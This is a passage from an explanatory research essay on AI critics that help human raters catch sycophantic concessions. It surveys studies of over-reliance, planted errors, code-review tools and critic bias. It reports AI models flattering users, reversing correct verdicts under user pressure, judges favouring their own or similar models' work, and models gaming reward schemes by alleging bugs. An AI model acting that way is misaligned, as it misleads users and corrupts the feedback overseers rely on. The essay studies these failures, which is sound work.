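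The training set would also need cases like version B, in which the user is right and the critic should leave the agreement alone. A critic that has seen a concession in nearly every answer will learn to report one. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in debugging models, which learned to treat correct programs as buggy when their only reward was for code that passed its tests. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a set-up that discourages this mistake. Half of the programs are correct. The model receives a reward of 0.3 for calling a program correct, whether or not it is, a larger reward *r* for an input that proves a bug, and nothing for a false alarm. Alleging a bug therefore has the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of proving one exceeds 0.3/*r*, or 30% if *r* is 1. A computer can check that proof by running the program, but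 a person would have to check most reported concessions.

Quality control could follow *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), in which models planted a single flaw in descriptions of machine learning experiments. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Automatic checks removed flaws that a reader couldn't detect from the text alone, as well as edits whose wording gave them away. Without the second check, a critic trained to find concessions might just learn to spot a contractor's prose within a chatbot's. Human reviewers judged about 86% of the finished items valid. The share could be lower for concessions, since people disagree about matters such as how much praise a poem deserves.

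A critic trained on planted concessions may learn to find those and still miss real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to notice errors planted in their working on arithmetic and small Sudoku puzzles. One model noticed 94% of planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of the errors that an ordinarily trained version of it made. The gap persisted in multiplication, even though the planted errors included nearly every mistake the models really made. These were tiny models checking their own work, so a large critic reading somebody else's answer may do better, and CriticGPT's training did carry over to naturally occurring bugs.

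One response is to collect unplanned concessions. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared bugs that a coding model inserted on request with bugs it caused by accident while adding a feature. The accidental bugs were more varied and harder to fix (Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them, against 55% of the deliberate ones), and made better training material for repair models. The equivalent for sycophancy would be to have an assistant talk to users who hold mistaken views, keep the replies in which it gives way, and pay someone to write down what it conceded. This costs more, because that person has to find the flaw instead of inventing it.

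McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the errors, and researchers have since tried this for software repair. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains one model both to plant bugs and to fix them, and reports that simply asking for bugs produced superficial one-line changes. Models have also planted errors outside ordinary code. In *FLAWS* (2025), a model inserts an error that undermines a scientific paper's main claim and explains it. In *FormalRx* (2026), one model plants errors in formal versions of mathematical statements and a second model checks those errors. The closest work on sycophancy is *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which generates artificial examples of several kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, to train detectors. None of these papers trains a critic on answers that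 correct a user but have had a concession edited in.

### Critics at work since 2025

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was starting to bring such critics into its rating process. The critics that companies have since described in the most detail help programmers instead, by reviewing code they are about to use.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. They call CriticGPT, which Trębacz had also worked on, unsuitable for deployment. CriticGPT was given one short piece of code, whereas the new reviewer can search a whole project and run programs. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5, these abilities led to more serious bugs found and fewer false alarms, which eases the trade-off between the two. A critic that can run version B could time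 it and discover that its objection is false before a rater sees the objection.

Where a trade-off remains, OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a correct comment saves an hour, it is worth posting when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If it saves only 10 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. Comments that influence preference labels probably call for more caution than comments that flag serious bugs. Making a right label wrong does about as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, so a comment that decides the rater's choice should at least be more likely right than wrong.

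OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the automatic checks that score code during training. It matters less if those checks are over-sensitive, and they can use extra information about the task. A critic for raters falls between the two, because its comments feed into training but a person has to read and believe them first.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Anthropic's equivalent uses several AI agents to look for bugs, then tries to verify each one before reporting it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this means an engineer closed the comment without fixing anything. The true rate of false criticism could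 be higher, because false criticisms that engineers ignored or obeyed wouldn't count. InfoQ (2026) also reports Anthropic's figure that the share of code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. That increase shows that reviewers commented more, but it is little evidence of how often they were right.

Meta lets some code changes through without waiting for a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that programmers later reversed these changes a third as often as others. But the system selects low-risk changes, so one would expect a lower rate even from a mediocre critic.

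Independent figures are less favorable than the companies' own. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on public Python projects. Developers marked 73% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67% of those from Cursor and 55% of those from OpenAI's Codex. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion and fixing a fault are separate events, so these rates don't show how many comments were correct.

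The developers' replies are more informative. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of AI comments that developers had left unresolved. In 67, the developer said the AI was wrong, and in 112, the largest group of refusals, the developer explained that the code was that way on purpose. A rater reading a critique of someone else's conversation can seldom say that something was intentional, because only the user knows what they meant.

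## The first objection: raters may defer to the critic

A programmer who tells an AI reviewer that it is wrong usually knows the code, but a rater may not know the code, the language or the subject. Such a rater has little more reason to trust the critic than the assistant. Doubters therefore expect raters to start deferring to the critic instead of to the user and the assistant. For example, a rater who used to accept "yes, linear" because the user and the assistant both sounded sure would now reject it because the critic sounds surer.

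That would be an improvement for version A, but it does harm for version B, where `known` is a set and the user is right. A rater who has never heard of hash tables would be right half the time by guessing between "yes, linear" and a reply that wrongly corrects the user. If the false criticism persuades them, they choose the wrong reply, and the preference label rewards the assistant for contradicting a user who was right.

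Accepting an AI's wrong judgement counts as over-reliance only if the rater alone would have done better. AI models tend to go wrong on hard questions, where unaided raters also struggle, so a study has to compare assisted and unaided raters on the same questions. CriticGPT's high rate of false criticism means that raters will often see criticism that could mislead them, but it doesn't measure how often they will accept it.

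### Convincing and wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, made this comparison with an early version of ChatGPT. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool other people. The crowdworkers were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and each of the others got a different kind of help. ChatGPT's explanations included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

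| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help, and worse than a coin. Whether the explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability *p*, then:

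change in accuracy = *p* × (gain when it is right) − (1 − *p*) × (loss when it is wrong)

Compared with no help, ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so they help overall if ChatGPT is right more than 35% of the time. Compared with the Wikipedia passages, the gain was only 8 points and the loss was 19, so ChatGPT has to be right more than 70% of the time. It was right a little more often than that, and accuracy was about the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%). The advantage of the explanations was speed, since people took about one minute per claim with them and two and a half with the passages.

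People who believed a wrong explanation often said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. Those who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. The false criticism of version B does not contradict itself. It quotes a real line of code, and its conclusion follows from its mistaken premise.

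### Which part of the help does the harm

*Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study of help for raters, tested which parts of an AI's output mislead people. Raters judged the accuracy of single sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's assistant, had given to real users. One illustrative sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". The answer key for each of the 1,918 sentences was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. The raters were crowdworkers whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and they could search the web.

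The AI helper was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on people's worked examples. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for and against each one, quoted useful passages, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict on whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of remaining outputs that gave that verdict.

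Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and a single unaided rater 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers used those 280 sentences to compare nine kinds of help with no help at all, with a separate group of about 70 raters for each.

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall |
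|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict alone | better | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse | no clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | worse (about 45%) | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | worse | no clear change |
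| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

(The 45% is an estimate worked out from the study's other figures.)

Raters who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled, so the overall figure doesn't show how closely the raters followed the AI. Taking a majority vote wouldn't fix this, because it strengthens a shared bias. If each of five raters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 41% of the time.

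The harm was clear only when raters saw a verdict with apparent support, either the reasoning or a confidence score. The score had this effect even though it never exceeded 62% on these sentences. Where the AI was wrong, neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict significantly lowered accuracy. But at least one of these smaller drops narrowly missed significance, so the study doesn't show that such help is harmless. An ordinary critique contains a verdict ("The running time is wrong"), a quotation from the code and an argument, which is close to the combination that misled raters most.

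Warnings and a bonus didn't solve the problem. The interface told raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading. In another experiment, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to raters who got at least 80% right. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), so they probably tried harder. But raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

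Only the selected quotations, which came with the search results, helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's searches may have turned up useful evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion. That would make sense for version B, where a critic that quotes the line `known = set(ys)` has given the rater what they need, even if it then reasons as though `known` were a list.

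### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

The DeepMind team also tested a way of dividing the work between raters and the AI. The AI rates every sentence, and its rating is final if its confidence is above 62%. Otherwise, several people rate the sentence and the majority decides.

On the 280 doubtful sentences, a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, 10.8 points better than the AI. These sentences made up about 15% of the total, so handing them to people raised overall accuracy by about 0.15 × 10.8 = 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. When raters saw the search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

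Both figures are probably a little too high. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a fresh set. Some of the raters who saw the quotations had also taken part before, so practice may explain part of their advantage. In a later round with more practised raters, dividing the work gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. But even these raters did worse on the doubtful sentences when they saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence score. Their individual accuracy was then 70.0%, compared with 74.1% without help.

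The scheme also changes what help raters need. They see only the cases where the AI is least reliable, so its verdict is least worth showing. A developer who tested critiques on a general sample of answers, then used them only on doubtful ones, could badly misjudge their value.

For preference labels, the scheme would depend on whether the critic's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. A critic that wrongly called version B quadratic in 18 of 33 attempts would send the case to a person, but one that made the mistake every time would have a confidence of 100%, and no person would see the case. DeepMind's fact-checker was fairly well calibrated, meaning its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but a critic that consistently favours the user's side may not be.

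### Mistakes that raters miss

How easily a rater can resist a wrong suggestion seems to depend on what they need to know to catch it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure presented as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had prepared these figures themselves, so they controlled every mistake. Participants caught 82% of typos such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and 31% of mistakes that broke one of the task's definitions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

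The false criticism of version B contains this last kind of mistake. To spot it, the rater has to know that Python searches a set differently from a list, because the criticism has no misquotes or misspellings.

Beck and colleagues also made disagreeing more work for half of the participants, who had to type the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A rating form that asks for a written reason only when the rater overrules the critic could have the same effect. Participants who had expressed more doubts about AI in an earlier survey missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, despite rejecting more correct figures.

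A rater judging the poem can be swayed without being provably wrong. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism", a task on which people often disagree. In the main experiment, the majority view of five unaided people matched 40% of the tags GPT-4 proposed. When people saw GPT-4's tags first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. It rose even when the interface said the tags came from an AI. People were no faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident in their answers.

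This isn't necessarily over-reliance, because GPT-4's tags may have been reasonable, but it creates a problem for anyone who uses assisted ratings to judge the AI that assisted the raters. GPT-4's average accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues compared its tags with those of unaided people, and 0.79 when they compared them with the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who tested a critic of poetry feedback this way would find that raters agreed with it, partly because its critiques had influenced them.

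### Evidence without a verdict

Supporters of critiques can reply that the critic doesn't have to give a verdict. For version B, it could show the line `known = set(ys)`, a sentence from Python's documentation about how long set lookups take, and the function's running times on 10,000 and 20,000 items. A rater who sees the running time roughly double has good reason to accept "yes, linear" without knowing what a hash table is.

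This remedy has the most evidence behind it. In both fact-checking studies, people who saw only source material avoided the losses in accuracy that came with wrong explanations. Adding source material to an explanation was much less effective. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given both the passages and a wrong explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% with the passages alone. Both groups took about as long, so the people given explanations had probably read the passages too.

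When the critic is right, showing raters only the evidence helps them less than also showing them the critic's reasoning and verdict. In the DeepMind study, raters were right on 79.3% of such sentences with only quotations and search results, and on 86% when they also saw the reasoning and verdict. Reading evidence also takes time, and search results on their own slowed raters down the most.

A critic can also mislead through its choice of evidence. One that looks only for faults might quote a true statement that set lookups are slow in the worst case but omit that they are fast on average. DeepMind's helper looked for evidence on both sides, and a program checked that every quotation came word for word from the search results. No web page can settle how good a new poem is, so the equivalent would be to quote the lines that don't rhyme beside the assistant's praise for the rhymes. None of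 these experiments tested anything like that.

Showing arguments for both sides is another way to avoid a single verdict, but it did little good. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw two opposing outputs did no better than unaided raters, whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers point out that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and that the amount of text may have put raters off. Si and colleagues found that two-sided arguments undid the harm of wrong explanations but also lost much of the benefit of right ones. ChatGPT could argue well for a falsehood. In support of a false claim that Joe Torre had the third-most wins of any baseball manager, it simply stated that he ranked third. (He was fifth.)

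### A first rating before the critique

Another remedy is to record the rater's own choice before showing the critique. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that making people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, but doesn't test this itself. Some annotation projects already work this way. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring facts about a speaker from what they say, showed annotators a model's labels only after their first judgement, so that the labels wouldn't influence it. The labels still helped annotators catch things they had overlooked, such as a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The project didn't compare this order with any other, so it doesn't show how much difference the delay made.

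A trial of this remedy should include a group of raters who take a second look without a critique, because some of the improvement after reading a critique may come from rereading the answer. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, a Google study, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to mark errors in machine translations and later review their own marks. With no outside help, the translators added 30% more error marks in one language pair and 41% more in another.

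A rater who knows nothing about sets is guessing when they first judge version B, so they have little reason to stand by their choice. But the developer still has a record of that choice. If the critic persuades many raters to abandon "yes, linear", the developer can send the case to a Python programmer before using the label.

### False criticisms on purpose

A developer can also plant criticisms known to be false and count how often raters accept them. Riley and colleagues did this with translations. On one document in each language pair, they marked words that no earlier rater had faulted and labelled them as major errors. They mixed these false marks with a human rater's real ones and didn't tell the translators where any of the marks had come from.

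The translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German, where the researchers had expected almost none. As professionals who could read both languages, they were better placed to reject a false mark than a non-programmer is to reject the criticism of version B. Most rejected the false marks, but one translator kept 78.8% of them.

Translators who started from an AI's real marks still produced ratings closer to the study's best human ratings than translators who started without marks, and took slightly less time. The translators given AI marks changed or deleted about half of them and added many more of their own. So some over-reliance doesn't rule out an overall benefit, at least among experts who add and delete marks freely.

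It is less clear that false criticisms would teach raters to be careful. Riley and colleagues used them only to measure over-reliance. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) found a short-term effect from the opposite kind of mistake, in which the AI failed to mark an obvious error in a spoiled translation such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before such a failure and 73% in the document just after it. Nobody checked whether the extra marks they rejected were wrong, so the translators may only have become more suspicious in general.

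Beck and colleagues found no such effect. Half of their participants saw three wrong figures at the start and half saw three correct ones, and the two groups did about equally well on the next seven tables. The results may differ because nobody overlooks the squirrels, while a person who misses a wrong figure has no reason to distrust the next one. If so, a developer would have to tell raters soon after each planted criticism that it was false and why.

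Even if planted criticisms taught raters nothing, they could help a developer find raters who defer, like the translator who kept 78.8% of the false marks. The test would also have to include sound criticisms, such as the good critique of version A, because otherwise a rater who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

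## The second objection: the critic may agree with the user too

Doubters expect the critic to err in favor of the user's opinion, which would make it more harmful for raters to defer to it than if its mistakes were unrelated to that opinion. Developers usually build the critic from the same kind of model as the assistant, so whatever makes the assistant agree with the user and answer "yes, linear" could also make the critic let that answer pass. The rater could easily take the lack of criticism as confirmation.

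The critic could pass the reply to version A for any of three reasons. First, it may have an agreement bias and go easier on an answer because it endorses the user's view. Such a critic might have pointed out the list search if the user had said nothing about running time. Second, the critic may write what raters approve of. If raters have marked down critiques that contradict a friendly answer, the critic may learn to ask for a code example and not mention the false claim. Third, the critic may share a blind spot with the assistant, so that both models count one loop and call the function linear whatever the user thinks.

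These biases enter at different points in training. A critic can inherit agreement bias from the assistant it was built from, which may have picked it up from a reward model that favours agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training against a reward model increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. The critic can also learn to please raters during its own training, in which people rank its critiques. Planted errors limit this, but only in the part of the critique that addresses them. Shared blind spots probably come from the text that both models learned from, and they will be worst if the same model serves as assistant and critic.

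### One argument, liked and disliked

The feedback experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes close to a direct test of a critic's agreement bias, since commenting on a text is what a critic does. They compared assistants' comments with and without an added sentence about the user's view. The texts were solutions to maths problems, 300 arguments that a model had written to contain logical errors, and 400 poems by models. In the added sentence, the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 read each new comment beside the original one and picked the more positive. This gives two measures:

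feedback positivity = share of texts where the comment is more positive with the added sentence than without it

feedback sycophancy = positivity when the user seems to favour the text − positivity when the user seems not to, averaged over the three kinds of text

A sentence with no effect would give positivity of about 50%. If positivity were 80% for texts the user liked and 20% for texts the user disliked (invented numbers), feedback sycophancy would be 60 points.

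All five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) adjusted their comments to suit the user. One of the arguments was that the sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all the visible colours. When the user liked it, Claude 2 called it a strong scientific argument with an accurate premise. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 said that the premise was flawed and that sunlight does not contain a true mix of wavelengths. The premise is correct, so the user's dislike led Claude 2 to make a false criticism. A critic with the same habit would be too gentle with answers that users like and unfair to those they dislike.

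The measure records how often the tone changed and ignores how much, so a slightly warmer opening counts the same as a reversed verdict.

### Newer models

Those assistants are long out of date, and the latest ones seem to flatter less. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports Anthropic's own audit, in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. The score measures unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a low score doesn't show that the model comments on a text the same way regardless of who likes it.

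Models differ greatly in how readily they agree with a user. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, 30 times per topic, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then a user stated the opposite preference without giving a reason. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdict in 5% of its answers and Mistral 7B, a small older model, in 56%. More capable models generally reversed less. A few of the reversals may have been reasonable, because the topics had no right answer and a person's preferences can affect what is good for them.

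Strong models can still be sycophantic on harder tasks. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* gave models self-contradictory maths problems, and classed 36% of the responses from GPT 5.2 at its "High" setting as sycophantic. Further preference training made such failures more common. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a user's wrong answer, with a reason, after each problem. Average performance fell by 7% to 34%, depending on how the suggestion was presented. Some of the best models, including DeepSeek V3.2, were highly vulnerable to wrong justifications that a model had written. A critic reading a sycophantic answer is in much the same position, because the assistant has supplied a fluent justification of the user's mistake.

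Longer reasoning may not help when the critic is unsure. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), three models answered the same questions with and without a user's wrong belief in the prompt. With reasoning switched on, all three more often changed an uncertain answer to the user's wrong one, and the rate reached 56% for Qwen. For initially correct answers, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

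A developer can't use a general sycophancy score to choose a critic either. One of the four tests in *Syco-bench* measures whether a model favours an idea more when the prompt credits it to the user rather than to somebody else, which is close to the "I wrote this" condition. Scores on the four tests were only weakly related, so a model that resists delusional claims may still overpraise the user's poem.

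### Instructions that reward agreement

Both the critic and the people who rank its critiques follow instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such instructions can affect training when an AI judge supplies the reward. From a list of 3,602 values, they selected 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy when they asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, but the rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

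The researchers also paired each value's rubric with one that stressed the opposite. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each of the 40 rubrics, then tested it on 3,328 messages containing user claims that might lead it to agree. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the rubrics that stressed the values and 36.93% with the paired ones, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. With a neutral judge, the average was 37.89%, so about two points of the gap came from stressing the values and one from stressing their opposites. The gap was 0.34 points at step 10 and was still growing when training ended.

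This suggests that a critic instructed to be supportive or constructive could learn to treat a blunt correction as a fault. The experiment doesn't show how large that effect would be, because it trained an assistant rather than a critic, used one small model, and concentrated on values picked because they looked likely to cause trouble. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. The neutral judge's 38% also indicates that most of the model's inappropriate agreement had some other cause.

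### What the critic knows about the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from information about the user. Many assistants keep a profile of each user and read it before they answer. When the researchers put a matching one-paragraph profile directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models from five companies. It rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were reacting to what the profile said and how it related to the claim.

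The profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths and science separated it from the message, adding 3.87 points. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

A critic that is given everything the assistant saw, including the user's profile, might therefore also lean toward agreeing with the user. Removing the profile is an easy precaution unless the answer depends on it. But the models in this experiment were replying to the user, and the profiles and messages were synthetic. A critic has less direct reason to please the user, and the study did not measure how a profile would affect one.

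### Judging an argument or answering a person

The difference between replying and judging does seem to matter. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each one another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one version, the reasoning came as the user's next message. In the other, the model saw both answers together and had to pick the more accurate one. About half of the original answers were right, and where they were wrong, the other answer was right.

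| Average over eight models | Rival answer comes from the user | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | 45% | 31% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for the right one | 66% | 56% |
| Difference | 21 points | 25 points |

(The two percentages for the neutral comparison are averages worked out from the results for each model.)

The models gave way less often as judges, and a larger share of their changes were improvements. GPT-4o mini was the exception and gave way more often as a judge. When an assertive user gave no reasons and said only "The answer should be C", or whichever wrong letter applied, models still dropped a right answer 76% of the time.

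This is encouraging for critics, which judge an exchange from outside. But when judging, the models still abandoned nearly a third of their correct answers. The comparison was also more neutral than a critic's usual task, in which a transcript shows what the user believes and the assistant agreeing. Kim and Khashabi didn't test that in-between case, and they used only questions with a fixed set of answers.

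### Mistakes that models share

None of this deals with a critic that would think version A was linear even if the user had said nothing. Two models can be equally accurate and make quite different mistakes, so a critic's accuracy doesn't show whether it will catch a particular assistant's errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap, starting from an existing formula:

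*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected by chance. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *c*_exp is 0.82. If *c*_obs is 0.91, then *k* = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independent errors and identical ones. The researchers' own measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

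They then had nine models judge answers from 39 others to a large set of exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct. It marked only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, even though Llama scored higher than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

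Using a critic from another company should help, but less than one might hope. Judges also favoured models outside their own family, and among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations on exam questions, and the judges were open models that newer models have since overtaken. A developer can still use the same measure of overlapping errors to choose, from several accurate critics, the one whose errors overlap least with the assistant's.

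Using a critic from a different model family won't necessarily remove agreement bias. The user profile pushed models from all five companies in the same direction, although by very different amounts. Hiding who wrote the answer is also worthwhile, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that a judge scores identical work higher when it is labeled as the judge's own.

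### Hiding the user's view

If the user's opinion influences the critic, the simplest remedy is to hide that opinion from it. For version A, the developer would delete the user's remark about linear time and show the critic only the code and the reply. The developer would also have to delete the word "yes" from the reply, because it reveals the user's opinion. The critic could still find that the stated running time is wrong, which may be all the rater needs.

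But a critic that can't see the user's view can't detect when the assistant gives in to it. Suppose the assistant first says that the function is quadratic, the user objects, and the assistant replies that it is "close enough to linear". Read alone, that last reply looks like loose wording, and only the earlier turns show that the assistant abandoned a correct answer. Similarly, a critic that isn't told who wrote the poem can call the praise too generous but can't determine whether the assistant was flattering the author.

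Jiang and colleagues show that a reversed verdict can be hard to recognise from the response alone. Given one reversed and one unreversed response, the best detector they trained would rank them correctly about 70% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Two small language models used as judges without special training scored 59% and 54%. A blind critic would have an easier job on version A, because the detectors didn't see the question, the researchers had told the models writing the responses not to mention the user's preference, and the topics had no factual errors to find.

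If the developer removes too much of what the user said, the critic may object to warranted agreement. For example, if the user had said that the lists never hold more than 20 items, "fast enough for you" could be justified, but a critic that couldn't see that remark would object to the answer. The developer needs to hide the user's opinions and keep the user's facts, but the two often appear in the same sentence.

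One way around this is to have the critic work in two steps. It first sees only the code and an open question, "How does the running time grow?", and commits to an answer. It then sees the full exchange and says whether the assistant's agreement fits that answer. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built works in the same order. It matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, and experts' judgments on 93% of another 99. They didn't test it without the first step, so its accuracy doesn't show how much that step helped. The method also needs an answer that can be checked, so it suits version A much better than the poem. A critic that thinks lists are fast to search will still commit to the wrong answer.

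An open-ended question matters because a wrong claim may sway a model even when it isn't attributed to the user. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, starts from the expectation that a stranger's opinion will shift a model's stated beliefs and that the user's opinion will shift them further. "How does the running time grow?" is therefore probably a better first question than "Is this function linear?", which contains the claim.

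A simpler remedy is to retell the exchange in the third person: "Someone claims that this function is linear. An assistant agrees." This keeps the concession visible and moves the critic closer to the neutral judge of the multiple-choice experiment, but it would help less if a stranger's opinion also pulls the critic. A developer can estimate how much it would help by using the design of *BASIL*, which compares a prompt containing no opinion, one with an unnamed third party's and one with the user's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic gives the reply to version A an 80% chance of being wrong when the prompt contains no opinion, 70% when a stranger calls the function linear and 50% when the user does. In log odds, the scale that *BASIL* uses, the estimate falls from 1.39 to 0.85 to 0. Retelling the exchange would then remove about 60% of the pull, and the rest would come from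 the claim itself.

The retelling should also leave out credentials such as "I've written Python for ten years". In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels naming the source of an answer changed judges' verdicts, and "expert" had more effect than "human". The judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the label, so a rater can't expect to find a critic's bias by reading its critique closely.

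### Reversing the user's view

A developer can test for the bias by changing the user's opinion and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the developer has 100 wrong answers like the reply to version A and 100 right ones like the reply to version B, all reworded so that they don't address the user's opinion. The critic reads each answer twice, once with a user who agrees with the answer and once with a user who holds the opposite view. The results below are invented.

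| When the critic objects | 100 wrong answers | 100 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the user thinks | 58 | 6 |
| Only if the user disagrees with the answer | 26 | 14 |
| Only if the user agrees with the answer | 2 | 2 |
| Never | 14 | 78 |

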